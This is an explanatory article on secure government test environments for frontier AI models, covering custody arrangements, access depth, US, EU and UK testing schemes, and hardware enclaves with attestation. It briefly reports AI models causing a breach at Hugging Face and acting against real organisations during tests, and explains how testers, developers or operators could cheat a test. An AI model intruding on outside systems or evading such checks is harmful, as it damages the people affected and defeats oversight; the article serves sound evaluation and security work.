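# Secure test environments for AI models under regulator control, and limits on taking models or data out

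## What a regulator-controlled test environment is

A regulator-controlled test environment is an arrangement in which a government body tests a powerful AI model on computers controlled by that body or a party it trusts. Rules and hardware limit what may leave, to keep copies of the model and secrets about it from getting out. The term *secure test environment* covers the staff and the rules as well as the machines. Existing schemes implement parts of this arrangement. Some give a government early access to unreleased models, some supply the isolating hardware, and others offer only a legal framework for a supervised trial.

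### Model weights and why nobody can recall a copy

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called the *model weights*, until the model produces useful output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines them as the mathematical parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. The weights are stored as files, and anyone with those files and enough computing power can run the model.

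A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers and only lets customers send requests can refuse a customer, fix a fault for everyone at once or switch the model off. It can do none of this to a copy running on somebody else's machines. Websites that host models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, can take a copy down, which deters casual users, but people who have already saved the files can keep running and sharing them. Filters on the developer's servers don't come with the copy, and whoever holds the weights can train out the safeguards that the developer trained in. *Uncontrolled deployment* means a model running where neither its developer nor a regulator can limit or stop its use.

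Meta's LLaMA model leaked in 2023. Meta had given it to approved outside researchers without restricting access to the underlying files, and the full weights appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, classes the leak as accidental exposure. The researchers' position was uncomfortably close to that of a tester.

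Governments still want outside tests because a developer under commercial pressure can miss faults in its own model, and officials want to know what a model can do before its public release. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Developers benefit too, since customers and officials are more likely to believe a result that the company did not produce itself. But developers worry about giving testers access to their models. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build, and a rival state that stole the weights could erase years of technological advantage, according to the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026). Governments also have secrets to protect. A good set of test questions about biological weapons is itself dangerous, and a developer that saw the questions could train its next model to pass them.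 Each side therefore wants to keep its material hidden from the other and to have no copies left over after the test.

### Three meanings of "sandbox" and "enclave"

People use these two words for a legal programme, a piece of software and a part of a processor, which have little in common.

A *regulatory sandbox* is a legal programme in which a regulator supervises the trial of a new product for a limited time. The EU's AI Act provides for such sandboxes. The firm may well run its product on ordinary computers, so a model can be "in a sandbox" in this sense without any physical containment.

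According to *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, a *software sandbox* is a controlled environment in which an untrusted application has only the permissions it needs, usually without access to the file system or the network. AI developers put models in software sandboxes when letting them write and run code.

The protected processor is a *hardware enclave*, also called a trusted execution environment. Computers routinely encrypt data in storage and in transit, but not while the processor is working on it in memory. According to the Confidential Computing Consortium (2022), an industry group, enclaves fill that gap by isolating data and code in use so that outsiders cannot read or alter them. Those outsiders include the machine's operator, which is why enclaves interest a developer whose model will be placed on a government's computer.

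A software sandbox prevents a program from accessing systems outside it. An enclave protects the code and data inside it from people outside, but if it has an open network connection, the model inside could still send messages to the internet. A regulatory sandbox provides neither protection unless its rules require the necessary equipment.

### One model through five steps

Suppose a company has finished training a model called Heron and plans to release it in two months. The company's own tests suggest that Heron might help someone make a biological weapon, and a government institute wants to check.

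The first step is intake, for which the institute needs either a legal power to call the model in or the company's agreement. The institute and the company then settle *custody*, meaning who physically and legally holds the model during the test and who holds the keys to it. They also have to fix which version of Heron is under test, because developers often keep changing a model until the day of release, and the institute could easily certify a version that is never released.

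The next step is isolation. The company sends the weights encrypted, and the institute loads them onto machines with no internet connection. A software sandbox limits what Heron can access when it runs code. A hardware enclave keeps the institute's technicians from reading the weights. The company can check this remotely through *attestation*, a signed statement from the chip that identifies exactly which software it is running. The enclave's protection holds only if the *trusted computing base*, the hardware and software it relies on, works as intended.

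Then the institute's staff test the model. They might measure whether Heron can help with weapons or cyberattacks, try to break its safeguards, look for deceptive behaviour, or compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without it. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign, treats at least 20 business days for testing as appropriate for most models. In practice testers have had much less. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK institute and the testing firm Apollo Research had under a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time testers can find the obvious problems, but they can rarely build a new test or rerun one that failed.

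Results must be reviewed before they leave the environment. This review is called an *output check*, and it is one form of *egress control*, which is any rule or device that limits what leaves. A page of scores is probably harmless, but a transcript in which Heron explains how to culture a pathogen is not. A large file of Heron's internal calculations is not harmless either, because a competitor might use it to work out how the company built Heron.

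The last step is exit. The institute destroys its copy of Heron and gives the company some evidence that it has done so. The company, which still has the original, then releases Heron, perhaps under conditions such as a stronger filter or a promise to keep the weights on its own servers. If the results are bad enough and the law allows it, the release may be blocked.

Anthropic, the UK institute and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, have tried the middle of this sequence in practice. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes how the model and a set of biology questions went into a hardware enclave. Anthropic could not see the questions, the institute could not see the weights, and the enclave produced certificates showing that it had run only code that both had approved. After setup, the evaluation took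 less than two hours. But the model was GPT-2, a 2019 model that anyone can download, and the questions were also public. Beers and Toner conclude that developers can no longer treat privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive reasons to refuse outside researchers. A test on GPT-2 is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, and they accept that the largest models will need significant engineering work. The exercise did establish that a company and a government can share control of a test, with each approving every computation.

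Other schemes cover the beginning of the sequence. US Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before wider release to trusted partners. It calls for protections against insider threats and for intellectual property, but does not specify whose computers the model runs on or what happens to any copies. Signatories of the EU code promise to give outside evaluators enough access, information and time, but the code also does not specify where the testing takes place.

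### Access depth

What the institute can learn about Heron depends on *access depth*, which is how much of Heron the staff can inspect. Charnock and colleagues divide access depth into three levels.

With *black-box* access, testers send prompts and read the replies. They can check, for example, whether Heron gives correct answers about dangerous pathogens when its filters are off. But they cannot try every prompt, so a clean result may only mean that nobody found the right wording. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable at finding backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

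*Grey-box* access adds some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word, and often lets testers train the model further on their own data. The institute can then test whether a determined user could bring out a skill that Heron does not normally show. This matters most if the company plans to publish the weights, because users could then do such training themselves.

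*White-box* access lets testers examine every part of a model. When Heron gets a question about pathogens wrong, they can check whether its internal activity suggests that it has the answer anyway. They can also look for patterns associated with honesty or lying, or alter the internal activity and see what changes. This gives the most accurate picture, though methods for reading a model's internals are still far from exact.

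Deeper access to a model creates more risk for its developer. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design, and in extreme cases someone with white-box tools might reconstruct some of the weights. Black-box access also carries some risk, because someone can train another model on the outputs, a technique called distillation that needs no access to the weights. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used mass automated queries to distill OpenAI's models.

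How closely testers can examine a model is a separate question from who holds it. A developer can offer white-box tools through a remote interface while the weights stay on its own servers, or it can invite the testers to its offices. Neither arrangement creates a second copy of the model, which is a serious argument against bringing models into a regulator's environment. But the developer would then control the machine used to test its own product. It might see the government's questions, and the testers would need another way to make sure that the model answering them is the one the company will sell.

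### Routes to uncontrolled deployment

A model can escape control in several ways, and a secure test environment helps with only some of them.

| Route | Step that addresses it |
|---|---|
| Theft from the tester | Isolation, the output check, and destruction of the copy at exit |
| A model acting on outside systems | Isolation, for as long as the test lasts |
| Theft from the developer | None |
| Deliberate release of the weights | None by technical means; a legal condition at exit could forbid or delay it |
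| Early release under commercial pressure | Intake and exit, if the law makes release wait for the test |

Of the ways a model could be stolen, the equipment protects best against theft from the tester. But the test itself creates that risk, so even perfect isolation would only return the overall risk to its level before the model arrived. A developer's partners are also a weak point. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that an unauthorised group had been using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group could use the model but, as far as the report shows, did not obtain its weights, so Anthropic could in principle still cut off the group's access.

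A model can also access computers without authorization, even if nobody steals it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI traced an intrusion at Hugging Face to one of its own models. Isolation guards against this during a test, but it doesn't control what the model does later, when customers use it.

Even a heavily guarded government test environment does not protect against theft from the developer, because the original weights stay on the developer's servers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, public case of weight theft up to December 2025, but it also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. Some security improvements could come quickly, but securing facilities and hardware supply chains would probably take years.

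Deliberate release is a different problem, since developers often have good reasons for it. Published weights let researchers study a model and let people with little money adapt it to their language or trade. Publishing weights is irreversible, and a test can show what is at stake beforehand, but the developer still decides unless a law provides otherwise. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of policy on open-weight models in the EU, the US, China and the UK, found no commonly adopted standard for when or how developers should release advanced models openly.

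Early release under commercial pressure fits the definition of uncontrolled deployment least well. If the company keeps Heron on its own servers, it can still withdraw the model after a hurried launch, although some of the harm may already have happened. It can't do so once it has published the weights. Requiring developers to wait for the test results before release, and allowing enough time to produce them, would help. The US order creates no such requirement, so a developer that is short of time can skip the test under that framework. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

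## Who can require a model to be tested, and who holds it during the test

Who holds a model during a test depends partly on whether its developer can refuse the test. A developer that volunteers can insist on keeping the weights on its own servers, while a regulator with the power to demand access has more say over the terms.

### Three forms of custody

If the developer hosts the test, it controls access to the model and can end the test at any time by closing the institute's account. A dishonest developer could also record the questions to train the next version of Heron, or connect the testers to a more cautious model, and the testers would have trouble proving either.

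If the government hosts the test, the company sends an encrypted copy of the model and, at some point, the key. After that, the institute decides when the test ends, and the company can't take the copy back unless the hardware allows it. Officials could run tests that nobody agreed to, keep a copy or use the model for other purposes. An intelligence agency, for example, would have uses for a model that is good at breaking into computers. The company can still cheat by sending a weaker version than the one it means to sell. One defence is for the institute to compare the *hash* of its copy, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, with the hash of the released weights. This only helps if somebody can check what the company's public service is running.

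A neutral third party, such as a national laboratory, could hold the machines for the company and the institute. It would be one more target for thieves, and its neutrality would depend partly on who pays it. Engineers can also split the decryption key so that Heron runs only when the company and the institute both supply their parts. Either can then prevent a test by withholding its part, and a company that expects bad results has a reason to do so. Split keys therefore require a rule for when one side withdraws, for instance that the model counts as untested and the company may not release it.

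| Host | Who holds the keys | Who can stop the test | Who could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The developer | The developer, at any moment | The developer, by swapping the model or recording the questions |
| Government | The government, once the developer has sent them | The government | The government, by keeping or misusing the copy; the developer, by sending a weaker version |
| Third party | The host, or both sides jointly | The host, or either side if they split the key | The host, alone or together with one side |

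Hardware enclaves complicate this picture, because they allow joint control whoever owns the machines, as in the GPT-2 exercise.

### Section 3 of the US order

The main US instrument is section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The text published by the White House gives the Treasury, the signals intelligence agency NSA (National Security Agency), and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up the scheme. They must consult White House officials and NIST.

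The agencies first develop a classified set of tests for a model's advanced cyber capabilities. They also set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The tests measure only cyber capabilities, so Heron, which worries the institute because of biological weapons, would fall outside the scheme unless its cyber capabilities also exceeded the threshold.

The NSA's director then decides whether a particular model is above the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company may not learn how close its model came to the threshold.

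Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

A draft of the order had asked developers to share their models at least 90 days before public release, according to Axios' *Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026). Insurance Journal (2026) reported that David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, called the cut to 30 days a "game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying new models. Testers lose time, though perhaps less than 60 days, because the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and the public may get it some time later.

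In return, developers are promised that the government's access will be subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. A rule on insider risk would address officials copying the weights, and a rule on use could stop an agency from using the model for its own operations. But under section 5, the order creates no new right that a party could enforce in court against the government. So a company whose weights leaked from a government facility could not sue under the order and would have to rely on a contract or some other law.

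Section 3 of Trump's order ends with an express ban on mandatory licensing, preclearance and permits, but the ban applies only to that section. Section 5 preserves every agency's existing legal powers, and the Commerce Department used one of them against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline and presented it to companies at the White House on 4 August. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among the attendees. The White House decided not to publish the document, so what outsiders know comes from journalists' sources.

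The reported scheme covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, cites a person familiar with the briefing who said officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. This reduces the risk of testing a version that is never released, but leaves the company less time to fix any serious fault the test finds.

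The custody terms are stricter than anything in the order itself. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that during the 30 days the models would sit in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several offices would conduct the review, and employees would have limited access to the models. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's employees, which would be a considerable concession, since companies routinely use unreleased models for their own research and engineering. The wording could also refer to government staff. The reported terms do not specify who owns the high-security environments. The scheme comes close to a full regulator-controlled environment if the government owns them, but if the developer does, the government is only asking a company to guard its own model more carefully.

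Models with published weights fall outside the scheme. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework explicitly does not restrict open models after release. Nolan found that even companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model. This gap is odd for containment, because nobody can recall published weights, so a test before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one. It is easier to understand politically, because many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, which have no reason to join a voluntary American scheme.

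The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) cites a White House official as saying that the government need not broadcast everything that is unclassified. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, but there is less reason to withhold the rules on who may hold the weights, how long they may keep them and how a developer can contest a decision. A thief would gain little from reading those rules, and companies that were not in the meetings need them to plan.

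More than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House in September to publish its AI review framework. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the August previews had largely left out smaller and open-source developers. Several senators had already asked which agencies would classify models as risks, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

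Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Commerce Department and the Treasury under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September. It wants information about the AI testing framework, the list of participating companies and the legal authority behind the scheme, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, which cites a letter from the National Cyber Director's office. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders did not know, including which models it covers.

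It is also unclear which companies are taking part. In August the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the companies involved (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

### The federal testing centre

Besides the NSA, the federal government has a civilian testing centre at NIST, part of the Commerce Department. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new name is the title of the NIST page describing its duties, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. CAISSI is the industry's main government contact for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Heron would therefore more naturally go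 to CAISSI than to the NSA.

In May 2026, before Trump signed the order, the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for tests before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which helps testers measure what a model knows when its safeguards would otherwise make it refuse to answer. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, which gives the centre at least a contractual basis for something like government hosting.

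CAISSI has recently worked mostly on methods. It is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring uplift, meaning how much a model improves what a person can do. According to NIST, the centre has also signed a research and development agreement with OpenMined, the nonprofit from the GPT-2 exercise.

The centre's independence is now in question. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by PBS News. A company that hands over an unreleased model has reason to care whether the results go to technical staff or to people who also handle the president's relations with that company.

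### Whether the scheme is voluntary

Critics with different politics argue that the United States now licenses frontier models in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, bases this argument on a sequence of events. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said the government had requested the limited launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Conner, who also wrote the think tank's article, concludes that a company watching Anthropic's treatment would understand what might happen if it refused.

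The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion in June. It also criticized the lack of a standard, arguing that nobody, apparently including the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval.

The administration answers by citing the express ban in section 3, and no clause in that section penalises a developer that declines to take part. But the critics point to pressure from export-control law, which the order doesn't change. That pressure applies whether or not a company has joined the framework.

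The argument's reach is less certain. Anthropic's case shows that the government can take a released model off the market, and OpenAI's shows that a company will change its launch when officials ask. Neither shows what would happen if a developer refused to submit a covered model and released it anyway, which would be the real test of the argument. The Center for American Progress also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

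On balance, the critics seem right about the effect on the largest developers. These companies now face much of the burden of a licence without being told what standard to meet or where to appeal, which a licensing law would normally tell them. In that respect they may be worse off than under an ordinary licence. Smaller companies may not know whether the scheme applies to them.

### The NSA's double role

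Another objection is that the NSA helps to set the threshold and its director alone decides which models cross it. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), argues that this leaves nobody outside with the expertise to catch errors. For example, a benchmark might overrate a model that has seen similar problems in training. Outside researchers would be unlikely to notice, because both the benchmark and the threshold are classified.

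Liu proposes that the Department of Defense appoint *federally funded research and development centres* as assessors. These non-profit bodies, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, work almost entirely for the government. They already hold defence contracts, have secure facilities and employ people who understand both AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when approving cloud services for government use.

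The proposal would help more with technical mistakes than with institutional bias, because the centres depend on funding from the department that contains the NSA. An intelligence agency has its own interest in early access to a model that finds software flaws, and an assessor that it indirectly pays may be reluctant to point this out. Liu accepts that another layer of review takes time, and 30 days leaves little of it. Still, the centres are plausible hosts for the third form of custody, because they could hold a model and report on it without giving the NSA's own staff the weights.

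### The European Union's power to demand access

The European Union has the legal power that the American order disclaims. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, evaluate a model when the developer's documents are not enough to establish whether the company is complying with the Act. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

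The Commission can request access through a programming interface, the kind of remote connection customers use, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines. Before making a request, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the company about its internal tests and safeguards. The Commission can also appoint outside experts to do the work, which partly answers Liu's objection to the NSA.

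The Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If an evaluation reveals a serious risk, the Commission can use other articles to require safeguards, restrict the model or order its withdrawal from the market. These powers are separate from the regulatory sandboxes in Articles 57 to 59, which companies enter by choice.

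Article 92 gives the Commission access to a model but does not settle who holds it during a test. If the Commission evaluates the model through a programming interface, the weights stay on the developer's servers, where the developer could swap models or record the questions. The broader phrase about technical means might support a demand for a copy, but a company would probably contest it, and the Act leaves the practical arrangements to implementing rules. The Act also generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so Article 92 fits models already on sale better than a model like Heron, which is two months from release. Once a model's weights are published, a fine or a withdrawal order would come too late.

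Staffing is another limit. The AI Office had more than 125 employees in 2025, and many of them worked on research funding, industrial policy or other parts of the Act. Evaluating a frontier model takes specialists, and developers pay them far more than the Commission can, so the power to appoint outside experts matters in practice.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has obtained secure access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The power in Article 92 belongs to the Commission, so ENISA could not use it and needed the companies' cooperation. Cooperation is faster, and it can let the agency learn what a new model can do to European networks before general release. But a company that consents to access can also limit it, and using a model over a secure connection does not give the agency custody of the weights.

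### The United Kingdom's voluntary access

The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has no legal power to demand a model and depends on agreements with developers. Its 30 assessments between 2023 and 2025 show that a tester can do a lot of testing with developers' consent, helped by staff whose findings the developers find useful.

The institute can also get unusually deep access to models, beyond what an ordinary customer has. Nolan reports that in tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, the institute gave the models internet access and switched off key cyber-safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. So the institute controlled much of the test even without a legal power, and it shared responsibility when the models then acted against real people and organisations.

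Testing by consent does not give the institute control over timing. It had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and could not have ordered Anthropic to wait. A developer that expected an embarrassing result could legally offer less time, shallower access or no access.

Both companies are also American, so decisions in Washington could affect the institute's access to their models. Conner lists as an open question whether the unpublished US framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Axios also found it unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner. If none can, the institute could lose early access to a model even when the developer wants to provide it.

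### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

In September 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require every developer of an advanced AI system to take part. On request, developers would have to hand over the system's code, training data, weights, and details of its architecture and training. Nobody could deploy an advanced system without complying, and violators would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

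The bill goes further than Article 92 on custody, because the department could demand the model's weights. It could then run the model on its own machines, with white-box access and no need to trust the developer's servers. The department is a reasonable host because its national laboratories have protected nuclear weapons secrets for decades and, unlike the NSA, it is not primarily an intelligence agency. The programme would also examine dangers beyond hacking, including loss of control over a system and its use as a weapon, so the concern about Heron would be within its scope.

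If every leading developer sent its weights to one department, a single breach could expose all of them, and the department would become one of the world's most attractive targets for attackers. The bill allows officials to request weights but does not require them to, so they could reduce this risk by asking for copies only when remote access would not be enough.

The bill identifies advanced systems by the computing power used to train them, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. A developer can work out for itself whether it has crossed this threshold, which it cannot do with a classified benchmark. But computing power is an imperfect measure of danger, because as training becomes more efficient, developers can build models with the same dangerous capabilities below the threshold.

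The fine may also be too small to deter the largest companies. A full year of violations would cost at least $365 million, comparable to the cost of building one leading model. A company that expected to earn much more than that from an early release might pay the fine, unless a court ordered it to stop.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. A newer bipartisan House proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would put oversight in a civilian-led federal framework. Its co-sponsor Lori Trahan, quoted by Nolan, argues that AI governance belongs where people can see and question it, not inside the national security apparatus. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional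 override.

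## How hardware isolates a model and proves what ran

A contract can forbid the operator of a computer to copy a model stored on it, but the operator's administrators can normally read everything in the machine's memory. They can also run a different program from the one they promised and report invented results. Hardware enclaves make both kinds of cheating much harder. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), an operator would need the chip manufacturer's help to get around an enclave that works as designed.

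### From a secret in the chip to the release of data

The manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into each processor. The chip uses these numbers to derive a private key for signing statements and a public key that anyone can use to check the signatures. The manufacturer vouches for each public key by publishing a certificate, so the company that made Heron can tell a genuine chip from a program imitating one. But anyone who extracted a chip's secret, or misused the manufacturer's certification keys, could sign false statements that looked genuine.

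When the enclave starts, the chip generates a separate key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops. No software can read the key, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data. The administrator can still see the enclave's pattern of memory use, as Gloria Z (2026) notes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*.

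The company also needs to know what software is inside. As the enclave starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control. The firmware, which is the low-level software that comes with the hardware, comes before the operating system, and the testing program comes last. One hash can cover a large amount of software, because the chip can keep adding new material to it. Powell (2022), in *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation*, gives the rule for AMD's processors in slightly simplified form:

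new hash = hash(old hash, next page of memory, description of that page)

The final value depends on every page and on their order, so changing one character anywhere produces a completely different hash.

The chip then puts the hashes in a signed report, called an attestation. AMD's reports also list firmware versions and settings, such as whether the enclave allows debugging commands. The software inside the enclave can fill another 64 bytes of the report, for example with the fingerprint of a public key it has just created. The company encrypts its material with that key, so only the enclave described in the report can decrypt it. Without the fingerprint, an operator could show the company a genuine report from one machine and direct the weights to another.

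A dishonest operator might also save a good report, change the software and present the old report. To prevent this, the company first sends a *nonce*, a random number it has never used before, and rejects any report not tied to it.

The company's software checks the signature, the nonce and every hash. It sends the key that decrypts Heron's weights only if everything matches. The institute runs the same checks before sending its test questions, so neither side has to trust the other's verdict. If the company sent the key before checking, the weights would be unprotected on a machine that nobody had verified.

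### Enclaves for processors and GPUs

Intel's version of this technology, TDX, and AMD's version, SEV-SNP, protect a whole *virtual machine*, a simulated computer with its own operating system, from the operator that hosts it. Intel's earlier technology, SGX, protected a single program and had little memory, so developers had to write software specially for it. Now they can run ordinary software in an enclave. AI companies have their own reasons to use enclaves, and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* lists securing model weights as one of two main reasons.

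Large models run on GPUs, chips that perform the same few operations on many numbers at once. A GPU has its own memory, which the processor's enclave does not cover. NVIDIA introduced the first commercial GPU enclaves with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. These enclaves work only alongside a processor enclave. Because an operator could tap the connection between the two chips, the processor encrypts data before placing it in a shared area of memory, and the GPU decrypts it inside its own protected region.

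NVIDIA has published few details of the design, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues pieced it together from patents, NVIDIA's drivers and experiments on an H100 (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2025). They found that a firewall keeps the operator out of the protected region and hides most of the GPU's control settings. When they scanned about 4.2 million addresses from outside, all but 1,042 returned a zero or an error. NVIDIA has not explained what most of the exposed settings do. The researchers also found that some information about commands to the GPU travels unencrypted, which could let an operator follow part of the enclave's activity.

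The GPU has its own burned-in key and produces its own report, with 64 records of its firmware and configuration. The verifying software compares these records with reference values it downloads from NVIDIA. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), GPUs of the newer Blackwell generation release the keys for their encrypted connections only after this check succeeds. The company therefore needs evidence about both the processor and the GPU before it sends Heron's weights.

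Sources disagree about whether Blackwell GPUs also encrypt their memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 does not and that the Blackwell B100 does, but no cloud provider then offered a B100 in this mode for testing. Yin and Wang tested the later B300 in *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) and describe its memory as fenced off rather than encrypted. Their account seems more reliable because it fits their finding that calculations inside the GPU run at almost full speed. The fence keeps out the operator's software, so encryption would mainly protect against someone tampering with the GPU itself.

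### Reproducible builds and the manufacturer's word

A matching hash proves that the enclave is running a particular file, but not what the file does. Suppose the institute publishes the source code of its testing software and the hash the company should expect. The hash is computed from the compiled program, not from the source code. Even if the company reads the source code and finds nothing wrong, the institute could have compiled different code, with an extra line that copies the weights, and published the hash of that program.

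The company can rule this out by compiling the published code itself and comparing hashes. This works only with a *reproducible build*, which produces exactly the same file every time. Many builds aren't reproducible, because the result depends partly on the machine that compiles the code. To make a build reproducible, engineers fix the exact version of every tool and library. The company can then rebuild the software itself or have an auditor do it. If the institute has substituted different software, one honest rebuilder can expose it by publishing the mismatch.

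A common alternative is for a trusted service, such as GitHub Actions, to compile the code and certify where the compiled file came from. This is easier, but both sides must then trust another party. Even Google's Confidential Space, the system behind a recent pilot with a Gemini model, doesn't have fully reproducible builds, because the builds require private signing keys that outsiders lack.

A hash can also cover too little. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI system by the security firm Trail of Bits, which found incomplete measurement to be an important source of vulnerabilities. If the hash leaves out a setting that the operator can choose at launch, the same approved software might delete transcripts one day and save them the next. Engineers therefore need to include every setting that affects the test in the hash. They also need to remove features such as remote login,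 because the hash describes what the enclave loaded, and an administrator who logged in later might change it.

Outsiders cannot rebuild the lowest layers of the trusted computing base. These include the processor's microcode, which translates instructions into basic operations, and the firmware of its security processor. Trask and colleagues accept this because users already depend on the processor's manufacturer for the signature on the report. They add that every user of the hardware gets the same low-level code, so an operator cannot use it to target one victim. This addresses fears about the operator well, but it offers little protection from the manufacturer.

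How much users must take on trust varies by manufacturer. Intel publishes the source code of its TDX module, the software that manages its enclaves, with instructions for building a file identical to the official one. NVIDIA has opened some of its drivers and verification tools, but most of the components that protect the GPU remain closed. Testing a large model requires both a CPU and a GPU, so opening Intel's software solves only part of the problem. Some manufacturers already use open designs for security chips, for example in Chromebooks, but fabrication is still hard to inspect, so users can't easily check that a finished chip matches its design.

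### From two millionaires to a regulator's test

A basic enclave protects one customer from the machine's operator, but a model test involves two parties who also need protection from each other.

Trask and colleagues start with a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them starts an enclave containing a short, open-source program that accepts two balances, outputs the name of the richer person, deletes everything and shuts down. Both millionaires read the program, check the enclave's hash and send their balances. The one who started the enclave learns no more than the other.

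In a model test, the weights and the questions take the place of the bank balances. The program is also much longer, because it includes the company's code for running the model and the institute's code for scoring the answers. OpenMined's PySyft software manages the exchange. The side that launches the enclave can switch it off but has no other privilege. Each side can provide a dummy model or dummy questions so the other can write compatible code. Both then upload their real material and review each other's code, and the enclave runs nothing until both have approved. The two sides also choose who receives the results.

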